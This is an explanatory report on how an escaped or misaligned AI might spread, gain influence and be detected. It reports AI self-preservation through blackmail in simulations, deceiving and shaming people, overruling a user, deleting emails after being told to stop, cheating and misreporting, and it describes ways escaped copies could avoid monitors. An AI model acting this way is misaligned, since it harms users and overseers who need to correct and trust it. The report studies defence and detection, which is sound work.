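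| Monthly income per copy | New copies each month | Found each month | Net change | 100 copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | 10% | 5% | +5% | 180 |
| $1,800 | 10% | 15% | −5% | 54 |
| $1,620 | 4% | 5% | −1% | 89 |

In the last row, a drop in income of only a tenth turns growth into decline. Most of the income goes on rent, so the surplus is small and a modest change in the market can remove it. An escaped system would have to compete with companies that sell the same kind of AI openly, with cheaper hardware and no need to hide.

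Large models would face a harder version of the problem, because a copy that needs 13 chips costs about $19,000 a month in rent alone. It could do more valuable work than a small model and handle many tasks at once, but AI agents have a poor record in business so far. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, failed to earn anything.

Copies on hijacked devices pay no rent, so income matters less. Like an infection, the population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, a copy has to make more than 20 attempts in its lifetime. Every attempt leaves traces on somebody else's network, even if it fails. A copy that made no attempts would be harder to notice, but it wouldn't multiply.

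Both versions assume that people find copies one at a time. In practice, copies of the same program share many features, so finding one may expose many others, and a software update can close the same security hole on millions of devices overnight. A population growing at 5% a month would need almost four years to recover from a purge that removed 90% of it. Ramnit did recover from a purge, but human criminals rebuilt it.

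An AI population might be able to change between purges. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic found that agents were getting better at passing their adaptations on to later copies. If the copies came to differ, discovering one would expose fewer of the others, but the copies would also be less certain to share a goal.

### The searchers and the rivals

Those looking for fugitive copies would include cloud companies, banks, police forces, security firms and the model's developer. Most of them already look for fraud and malware every day, and they could remove a copy without knowing that an AI system was responsible, for example by closing an account over a suspicious payment. But they work under different laws, and a hidden cluster in a country that refuses to cooperate could survive all their searches. Even to delete Coreflood from American computers, the FBI needed court approval and each owner's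 consent.

In a preliminary study for the research organisation RAND, published in November 2025, Vermeer examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. The three options he considers are electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to act against the rogue AI. The pulses would destroy electronics that people depend on. An internet shutdown would cut off hospitals and banks, while a copy with its own model could keep running until the connection returned. A government would probably hesitate for a long time before using either measure, and the rogue AI would benefit from the delay.

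The third option resembles LeCun's answer to Russell, that a second machine designed solely to stop the first would win. Cruder programs have already competed for the same devices. Hajime, a worm discovered in October 2016, spread through household devices at the same time as Mirai and appeared to be designed to secure the ones it reached. BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, permanently disabled insecure devices so that no botnet could use them, though this harmed the devices' owners. Neither program ended botnets of household devices.

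An AI searching for escaped copies would have better hardware and would usually be a newer model. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, after a year the newest systems could handle tasks eight times as long as the escaped model could. The searcher would have to be trustworthy, though. OpenAI's agents joined one another's cheating in July without anyone telling them to, so it would be unwise to rely on a model to hunt for copies of itself.

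Other AI systems that had escaped human control would also compete for poorly protected machines and paid work, and a careless one could prompt a security update that shut out all the others. Some might cooperate, but an agreement between systems with different goals would last only as long as it suited each of them.

The escaped AI could try to keep up by improving itself, but it would have far fewer chips for training than its developer. Replacing its weights with those of a newer open model would take much less computing power. The population would then be more capable and harder to remove, but it would lose any of the original system's goals that the old copies had not written into the new model's instructions.

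## How could an AI gain influence over people and devices?

A hidden copy of an AI system can write text and send commands to other computers. For anything else, it needs a person who will act for it or a machine it can control. It cannot replace a failed chip or collect a delivery by itself, and it runs on hardware that people maintain. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal paper from 2026, argues that an AI agent could overcome these limits by hiring people, because it would gain their physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving objects.

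Writers on AI takeover have suggested that a system could get people to act for it by persuading, deceiving, paying or threatening them, or by becoming something they do not want to lose. It could also take control of connected devices and use them to do some jobs without people. Bostrom's "social manipulation" superpower covers persuasion and deception, but at a level far beyond anything current systems have shown.

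### Can words alone bring power?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that an AI system could become powerful without robots. He points out that the most powerful people in history were not the strongest physically. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained control of large parts of the world by using words to get millions of people to fight for them. An AI system that could entice or coerce people in the same way could have them do the physical work.

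These examples show that a ruler does not need physical strength, but they are weaker evidence that words are enough. Stalin owed much of his rise to his post as general secretary of the Communist Party, which gave him control over appointments. Hitler's party won about a third of the vote in November 1932, and President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor two months later. Many other ambitious speakers failed, so the three who succeeded are a poor guide to the odds of success.

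A dictator's power also depends on what people expect of one another. A soldier obeys partly because he thinks the other soldiers will obey too, and will punish him if he refuses. An AI system that won over a million people in private conversations would lack this kind of power over them, at least until they knew about each other. But it could hold a million conversations at once, which no dictator could do. Whether that would make up for the difference depends partly on how much one conversation can influence someone, which researchers have measured.

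### What one conversation does to an opinion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group. The most persuasive of the standard models, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points on average.

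Personalization and larger models, two common fears, added little persuasive power. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, and ten times as much training compute added only about 1.6 points. Training aimed specifically at persuasion could matter more. It raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a home computer, so a hidden copy on weak hardware might still be persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

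*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a neutral chat.

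| Human persuaders | Average effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

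The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This is somewhat reassuring to anyone who fears an AI that understands people so well that it can talk them into anything. It is less reassuring that participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

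When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

A system building influence would need people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In the last of the four experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) also found that language models wrote better donation appeals than people did.

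In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI, for about seven minutes on average, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

Different versions of the AI did best at changing opinions and at collecting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI seeking helpers might therefore gain more from people who already sympathised with the cause it claimed to support than from converting others.

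However, signing a petition and giving away a few pence are easy, and the researchers paid participants to take part, so the results are poor evidence that a chatbot could get someone to break the law or betray an employer. They also don't show whether a model would try to persuade people without being told to, because the researchers instructed every model to persuade.

### Paying people

Paying someone to do a job takes much less persuasion. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July. It also notes that no legal system recognises an AI employer as a person.

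RentAHuman has far more workers than jobs. An Ars Technica reporter spent two days looking for jobs there and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings public on 20 February, which had attracted 50,953 applications. The median pay was $25 per worker.

It is hard to tell how many of the employers are AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the listings came through software connections instead of the ordinary website, but people can use those connections too. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 779 task listings at the end of May, almost all on RentAHuman. Only 72 had a label linking them to an agent or bot, and those came from 20 account names. Almost half of the 779 were for tasks in the physical world.

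Few AI agents seem to be hiring people this way, but a hidden system would need willing workers, whether or not other AIs were hiring. It might not even have to hide what it was. In February, the site's own data listed the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including every one that had come through a software connection. Workers could not reliably tell who was paying them, or whether the payer was a person.

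Agents have also hired people for regular jobs. Andon Labs, the company behind a San Francisco shop, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent running a café for the same company also screened CVs and made job offers by itself.

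Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that telling them "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Withholding this information helped Luna fill a vacancy, which is an ordinary business aim, but a system with worse aims could do the same. AISI's agents went further and invented identities to deceive a real person.

Luna relied on people throughout. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Staff told Luna to look up its own attendance policy before it recommended dismissing someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and they reviewed the recommendation before acting on it. The Next Web also reports that the shop has not made a profit. Current agents can evidently recruit workers when someone else provides the money, but a hidden system would have to earn the money for wages itself, and there is little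 sign yet that agents can do that.

### Blackmail in invented companies

Threats could work on people who would not be moved by money or argument. In 2025, Anthropic used simulations of invented companies to test whether AI models would make such threats. An AI agent working at the company learned that an executive was having an affair and that the company planned to replace the agent with another AI system. Most models threatened to reveal the affair. iAfrica reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek R1.

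According to Fortune (2025), the researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real workplaces usually offer better alternatives. The rates therefore do not show how often an agent would blackmail anyone in practice, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. Still, the result cannot be dismissed as play-acting, because in the same tests Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test.

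According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. The company thinks earlier models' blackmail came mostly from the first phase of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and that later safety training failed to remove it. That training consisted almost entirely of chats, with no examples of agents using tools.

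To correct the problem, Anthropic trained a model on examples of good conduct in situations very similar to the test, but this only reduced its rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%. Examples in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice worked equally well, even though they looked nothing like the test. That makes the improvement more reassuring, because it suggests the models learned something more general than how to pass the test.

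Good behavior in the blackmail test may still not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out that Claude would, in some situation, choose to do something catastrophic on its own.

At least one AI agent has tried to coerce a real person. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. When the volunteer in charge rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him personally, to pressure him into reversing his decision. This was public shaming rather than blackmail, and the agent's goal was only to have its code accepted.

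### A model that people did not want to lose

An AI system can also gain influence without trying to. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older model. Thousands of people protested. *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and about 13% came from people who relied on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

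OpenAI restored the model within days. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they do not represent all ChatGPT users, but a small, vocal group was enough to reverse the company's decision. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying customers needed more time to move their work to other models.

The second campaign to keep GPT-4o failed. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of daily users still chose it, according to company figures reported by PiunikaWeb (2026). A petition to keep it gathered more than 22,000 signatures, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*.

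People defended GPT-4o because they liked it or needed it, and their efforts helped keep it in ChatGPT for another six months. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model requested the campaign or had information about it. Such resistance is a problem for a company that wants to switch a model off, whatever the model's motives. Training can also produce this resistance by accident, because people may become reluctant to lose a model that has learned to give answers they like.

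However, people can like a model without obeying it. GPT-4o's defenders wanted to keep talking to it, but they were not carrying out its instructions. A misaligned model could try to go further and turn affection into obedience, but users or the developer might notice.

Companies' dependence on AI for work may be harder to undo than users' affection for it. OpenAI could disappoint 0.1% of its users without losing much. A company whose AI system writes most of its software would find it much harder to stop using that system, even with good reason. In *AI 2027*, the AI gets most of its power from this kind of reliance.

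### Robots and other connected devices

An AI system that could operate machines would need fewer people. Anthropic researchers tested language models with several methods of controlling robots and reported that the models are quickly getting better at robotics. With a suitable method, the models could complete real navigation or object-handling tasks. Newer models were much better at changing their approach and at turning what they saw into the right action.

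In the same research, language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but did much better when they directed a separate controller that had already learned how to move that robot. At the time of publication, no leading model could control a humanoid without such a controller. A system that took over a robot would therefore also need the robot's controller, and the owner could still cut the power.

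Delay is another limit. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by MIT, notes that language models think slowly between commands and that internet connections add to the wait. The essay suggests that engineers will probably overcome these delays and that agents may soon be able to use any robot or internet-connected device.

Most connected devices are much easier to operate than a robot. A camera, an electronic lock or a payment terminal needs only the right command from someone with permission. Luna, an AI system, runs its shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and a company card, and relies on its staff for physical work. In the near future, an AI system that can act in the physical world is more likely to look like this than like an army of robots. The arrangement is fragile, as a failed sale in June showed. Two doctors tried to buy mugs from the shop while Luna was offline,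 and the employee on duty had no authority to take their money.

### Access that people hand over

Many people now give AI agents the kind of access that a hidden system would otherwise have to steal. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through any account the user connects. Meta has a competing agent called Muse.

An AI agent with access to someone's email account can write to the owner's friends and colleagues, who have good reason to trust the address. It can do this without persuading the owner of anything. It also has a great deal of information about the owner, who expects it to act without asking each time.

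One simulation by Lynch and colleagues shows how an agent might use such access against its owner's wishes. GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was hiding a payment to himself from his investors. In one run, the agent passed internal information to a lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but later, while he was away, it wrote to investors to warn them not to rely on his figures. Many people would sympathise with the agent, but it had overruled its user and used his accounts to influence other people, and an agent with a mistaken or harmful goal could do the same.

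Agents can affect strangers too, often for trivial reasons. The Next Web mentions an agent in Australia that removed a person from a gym's waiting list because the booking system allowed it.

A developer can usually cut off millions of these agents at once, which makes them less useful to an escaped copy than to a misaligned model still in service. But the developer must first notice that something is wrong and be willing to interrupt a service its customers depend on.

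### Do small effects add up?

The best argument against AI persuasion as a route to power comes from the persuasion experiments. A shift of 12.9 points that shrinks to 1.9 within months would not give anyone control of a country. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuasive system still has to reach people, which is difficult when platforms check identities and people have limited attention. Conversations in their main experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would argue about policy with a stranger for that long outside a paid study. Institutions also require signatures, second opinions and reviews, so persuading one person is often not enough.

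Those who worry more reply that an AI system could talk to the same person many times. In the 2025 study, around 40% of the effect remained after a month. Suppose that each conversation moves someone 10 points and that 40% of the total shift survives each month. With one conversation a month, the shift levels off at about 17 points. With four a month, it levels off at about 49. This is surely too high, because later conversations would repeat much of what the person had already heard, and nobody has run such an experiment. Still, the calculation suggests that the number of conversations could matter more than how persuasive each one is, and many people talk to the same assistant every day.

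An AI that needs only a few human helpers could also find them by contacting many people, though this would make it harder to stay hidden. If one person in 10,000 would do a strange favour for an unknown employer, an AI that contacted a million people would find about a hundred helpers. But if only one in a thousand of the others reported the approach, there would be about a thousand reports.

The argument that an AI could gain influence by talking to many people over a long time is much stronger for some systems than for others. A popular assistant already has users who return by choice, though its developer can search the records of what it tells them. An escaped copy would start with no audience, no reputation and little money. It could pay people to run errands and might find a few willing to do more, but the experiments give little reason to think it could persuade a whole society to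 hand over control.

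## What evidence would show that a stage had begun?

The first sign of a takeover stage would probably look like a routine problem. A finance department might find a bill for servers that nobody remembers renting, or an employee might realise that no colleague has ever met the boss. These nearly always have an innocent explanation. They count as evidence only if they are more likely when an AI system is acting on its own than when someone has made a mistake or committed ordinary fraud.

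*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists signs that people outside the AI companies could look for. It draws on 14 anonymous interviews with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and human rights investigations. Many of its methods come from open-source intelligence, which draws conclusions from public information such as company filings and social media posts. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Bollinger and colleagues then knew of no confirmed loss of control on which to test their ideas, and they present them as a first attempt.

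### An agent that escapes and one that people let in

The paper describes two hypothetical threats. In the first, a "power-seeking agent" escapes its developer's control and gathers computing power, money and other resources. This roughly corresponds to the stages of covert spread and building influence. In the second, called "institutional compromise", an organisation gives an AI access to important systems, and the AI goes beyond what the organisation intended.

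In the example of institutional compromise, a defence ministry lets an AI system manage military supplies. The system starts rerouting deliveries according to its own assessment of threats, and its explanations satisfy the officials who ask. After six months the ministry depends on it. Nobody discovers that forward positions are short of supplies until fighting starts.

An escaped agent should be easier for outsiders to detect, because it needs machines and accounts that belong to other people. The supply system already has all the access it needs, so there would be no break-in to discover. Someone would have to notice that its decisions no longer matched the ministry's aims. Bollinger and colleagues still think monitoring should focus on institutional compromise first, since it requires only abilities that AI systems already have. As a small real example, they cite an Amazon coding agent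 that received a routine repair job in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the whole environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

Neither threat says much about hidden self-improvement. Most evidence of that would be in the developer's own records, where outsiders cannot look.

### Signs of each stage

The table combines traces from *Signals in the Noise* with others that the experiments and incidents suggest. The last column is based on judgement rather than measurement.

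| Stage | Sign | Who could see it | Innocent explanations | How strongly it would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden self-improvement | A model does much better after extra training than it did in tests | Developer, outside testers | The training taught it something, or the test was poor | Weak alone; stronger if the tests understated only its dangerous abilities |
| Hidden self-improvement | Chips run a training job that no employee ordered | Developer, its cloud company | A forgotten job, or an error in the records | Strong once staff have ruled these out |
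| Hidden self-improvement | A model's account of its work does not match the logs | Developer, business customers | A mistake or an invented answer | Moderate if it keeps leaving out the same kind of action |
| Covert distribution | The model's weights turn up outside the company | Developer, security firms, government | A leak or human theft | Very strong evidence of a copy; weak evidence that the model made it |
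| Covert distribution | A machine with no need for AI keeps contacting an inference provider | The provider, the machine's owner | A new app, or staff using an AI tool | Weak alone |
| Covert distribution | The same agent runs on unrelated machines whose owners did not install it | Cloud companies, security firms, government | Malware run by people | Strong if investigators find no human controller |
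| Building influence | An account earns money and spends it on computing, with no identifiable person behind it | Bank, cloud company | Fraud, or a business with poor paperwork | Weak alone; moderate alongside a sign of covert distribution |
| Building influence | Workers take orders from an employer nobody has met | The workers, hiring sites, the public | A remote company or a human scam | Weak |
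| Building influence | An institution's decisions drift from its stated aims after it adopts an AI system | The institution, government auditors, the public | New policy, poor management or corruption | Weak at first; moderate if the drift follows the system's advice |

The strongest signs involve things people can count, such as chips and copies of files, but even these may not show who was responsible. If a developer found its model's weights on a foreign server, theft by human spies would be a more likely explanation than self-exfiltration, because spies have long stolen secrets and no model is known to have taken its own weights.

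Most of the strong signs are also visible only to companies. A member of the public might come across the mysterious employer but will never see a company's list of training jobs.

### What outsiders can monitor

Bollinger and colleagues rated 12 traces by how feasible they are to monitor and how much they would reveal.

| Feasibility | High value | Medium value | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Users' transcripts of AI systems misbehaving; output that goes far beyond what the task needs | Public budgets and purchasing records; public code; databases of AI incidents | None |
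| Medium | Traffic to inference providers; plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | The security of companies that supply AI agents; recognisable habits in how agents set up websites and servers; decisions that no person would be likely to make | Activity that is too fast or continuous for a person |
| Low | Unexpected connections, or copying, across machines | None | None |

The paper recommends starting with users' transcripts, unexpected connections between machines, and mismatches between what a system says and what it does. Unexpected connections are an odd choice for investigators without special access, because the paper rates them as hard to monitor unless regulators open up private data. Public records of internet addresses provide some evidence, but cloud companies hold most of the useful logs.

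The paper describes an experiment that shows how investigators can find a mismatch. Researchers asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, and it succeeded. In a separate instance, however, the agent made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until the researchers read the logs. An agent that is only trying to complete a form could easily do this, so one such mismatch is poor evidence of a hidden plan.

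Three of the specialists discussed how to tell an AI acting on its own from a person using AI. All three thought the best clue was output that was out of proportion to the task, such as a highly sophisticated attack with a trivial aim. The attack on Hugging Face, which was mainly an attempt to cheat on a benchmark, fits that description well. But this is a sample of only three people, and none of them had seen a confirmed attack by a rogue AI. A person with a petty grudge and a very capable agent could produce the same mismatch.

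The specialists considered timing the least reliable evidence. An agent on a code-sharing site once worked for 56 hours without a break, which no human could do, but ordinary automated programs also run day and night.

### Why a few large providers matter

Most agents rely at every step on a large model in a distant data centre. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that running a leading model takes at least eight to 16 specialised chips, and that some designs need 72 or more. Few companies provide this on a large scale, so an agent that depends on a leading model has to keep contacting one of them. The director called monitoring that traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

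The paper adopts this view because an agent cannot use a distant model without sending traffic to it, whatever the agent's goal is. The model's provider can see which account is paying and how many requests arrive, and the owner of the agent's machine can see where the requests go. If a hospital's heating controller began sending thousands of requests a day to an AI company, the hospital would have good reason to investigate.

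The same traffic from an office computer would mean little, because so many ordinary programs now use AI. Bollinger and colleagues accept that volume alone is unreliable and that only unusual scale or timing stands out. Another interviewee, a software engineer, thought it was futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, and suggested treating agents like any human intruder. That may be enough for a cloud company, which can close an account that is attacking its other customers without establishing who or what is behind it.

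A company can also have the traffic without recognising what it means. OpenAI ran inference for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it found them through an alert about its own research systems.

The method works less well when the model runs on the same machine as the agent, because nothing is sent to a provider, so there is no bill and no outside company that could notice. The interviewees were not very worried about this, since models on home computers costing less than $5,000 reasoned poorly. One also expected rising hardware prices to push more AI work into large data centres. Palisade's and Anthropic's replication experiments with small models make their view seem less reassuring.

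A large model that had escaped with its weights would not contact an inference provider. Traffic to these providers is therefore good evidence about agents that use a provider's model, but much poorer evidence about copies that run on their own weights. Such a large model would still need many specialised chips, so the company renting them out would be in the best position to notice it.

### What the Loss of Control Observatory has collected

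The Loss of Control Observatory looks for users' reports of AI systems that deceive people or ignore instructions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe how they built the prototype and what they found with it between October 2025 and March 2026.

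The researchers first searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI, included a word suggesting deception or alarm, and had an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the clearly irrelevant ones and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. Only 895 scored 5 or more, and after merging duplicates the researchers had 698 separate incidents.

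| Score | What it means | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, with innocent explanations less likely, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
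| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious scheming | 0 |

The only score of 8 went to the agent that publicly attacked a matplotlib volunteer. To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. Opus's ratings matched their joint ratings slightly better than the experts' individual ratings matched each other.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues call behaviour misaligned if it goes against what the user or developer intended, and covert if the system conceals something. They count it as scheming only if it is both. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop, which was misaligned but not covert. An agent built on Moonshot's Kimi pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours, which the researchers classed as strategic deception. Another agent, named JARVIS, created a second agent without asking because it had too much work. The researchers classed this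 as self-replication, although it is closer to an overloaded service adding copies than to an escape.

They found nothing catastrophic, and most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. They also admit that scheming is hard to tell from malfunction. An agent that deletes the wrong files may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have misunderstood the task.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold. More people were using agents by then, and new agents had come out, so the increase does not show that any given model had become worse. Measuring that would require knowing how many conversations had gone well.

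Newer figures need similar care. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives 306 incidents in July, 158 in June and 1,664 for the year so far. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of growing risks* (2026) presents July as a record, though the earlier study had counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. If the yearly total runs to the end of July, the first five months averaged 240, so June was unusually quiet and July's near-doubling from June exaggerates the trend. OpenAI's disclosure in July may also have prompted more people to post.

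The collection is good evidence that AI systems sometimes deceive ordinary users. It is much weaker evidence about takeover stages, because it contains only what users noticed and chose to share.

### Why most alarms would be false

The Observatory kept fewer than one in 200 of the posts that passed its first filter. That filter was deliberately broad, but even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare enough.

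Suppose a cloud company has a million customer accounts and escaped AI systems secretly run ten of them. An alarm goes off for 99% of the accounts run by escaped systems and for 1% of the others. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such an alarm. METR (2025) pointed out that even monitors for ordinary agent misconduct are hard to assess, because researchers lacked public collections of realistic cases with known answers.

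The alarm will pick out about 9.9 of the ten rogue accounts and 1% of the 999,990 innocent ones, which is about 10,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an escaped system runs a flagged account is:

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%

The alarm still raises the probability of that possibility about a hundredfold from one in 100,000. Suppose the company has two more alarms, equally accurate and independent of the first, perhaps one that monitors payments and one that monitors what the account's machines connect to.

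| Alarms that have gone off | Rogue accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Chance that a flagged account is rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Three signs that are each nearly worthless alone can therefore make a strong case together, but only if they are independent. If the first two alarms both tended to go off for new start-ups, for example, half of the innocent accounts flagged by the first might also set off the second. About 5,000 innocent accounts would then set off both, and an account that set off both would have only a 0.2% chance of being rogue.

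Outside information can help as much as another alarm. If a developer reported a theft of weights and investigators narrowed the search to 1,000 accounts that included all ten rogue ones, a single alarm would be right half the time. This is a good reason for developers, banks and cloud companies to share what they find.

False alarms also take up time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Reading 20,000 episodes at ten minutes each would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. Companies will have to let AI models do much of the sorting, so the evidence will depend partly on how reliable those models are.

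### Who has to report the signs

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a July 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would add a national reporting duty.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
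|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models | Companies that sell access to very costly AI systems and earn at least $500 million a year from them |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | The US Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of two to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 15 days |
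| A model conceals an ability or action | If it leads to serious harm | If the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | If the model conceals it from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism |
| A model takes its own weights | The code allows five days for a report | If someone is hurt or killed | If the model gains access to them without permission |

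SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Of the requirements in the three, this is the closest to a routine check for hidden self-improvement.

In the United States, the bill would fill a gap in evidence about covert distribution. It would require a developer to report that its model had copied its weights to a foreign server even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 does not. The government could also order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident, and the company would then have to preserve the weights and records. The Office of Congressman Lieu, the bill's sponsor, says this would help people learn from failures. Investigators could run the same model again to see how it behaves.

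The bill has weaknesses as a source of evidence. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and most of the 2026 break-ins began in tests. A lawyer could argue that an agent attacking a real company had left the test, but the text does not settle this. Reports to the government would also be exempt from freedom of information laws, so the public might never see them.

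Outside tests, the bill may cover too much. It defines loss of control as an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could include an agent that cheats on an ordinary programming job. Homeland Security might then receive thousands of trivial reports and have the same problem the cloud company had with its alarms. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* says the bill is broader than some state laws, but that its revenue threshold will probably limit it mainly to major developers.

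Information may arrive too slowly under all three. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that an emergency response may need it within hours or even minutes.

None of these measures is aimed at the banks and cloud companies that might see an escaped copy first. Banks already have to report suspicious payments, but those reports go to financial investigators who are looking for human criminals. Bollinger and colleagues found no institution that combines such evidence to look for loss of control. They propose an international monitoring body independent of the AI companies, and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation.

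### A hidden stage and no stage can look alike

If a company's monitors find nothing for a year, its records could look the same whether no stage has begun or one has begun and the monitors missed it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do, even though companies moved quickly to tighten security after the summer's incidents.

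A year without a detection is more reassuring when the monitors are better. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a stage has begun. If its monitors would catch nine such stages in ten, a year without a detection lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would catch only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%.

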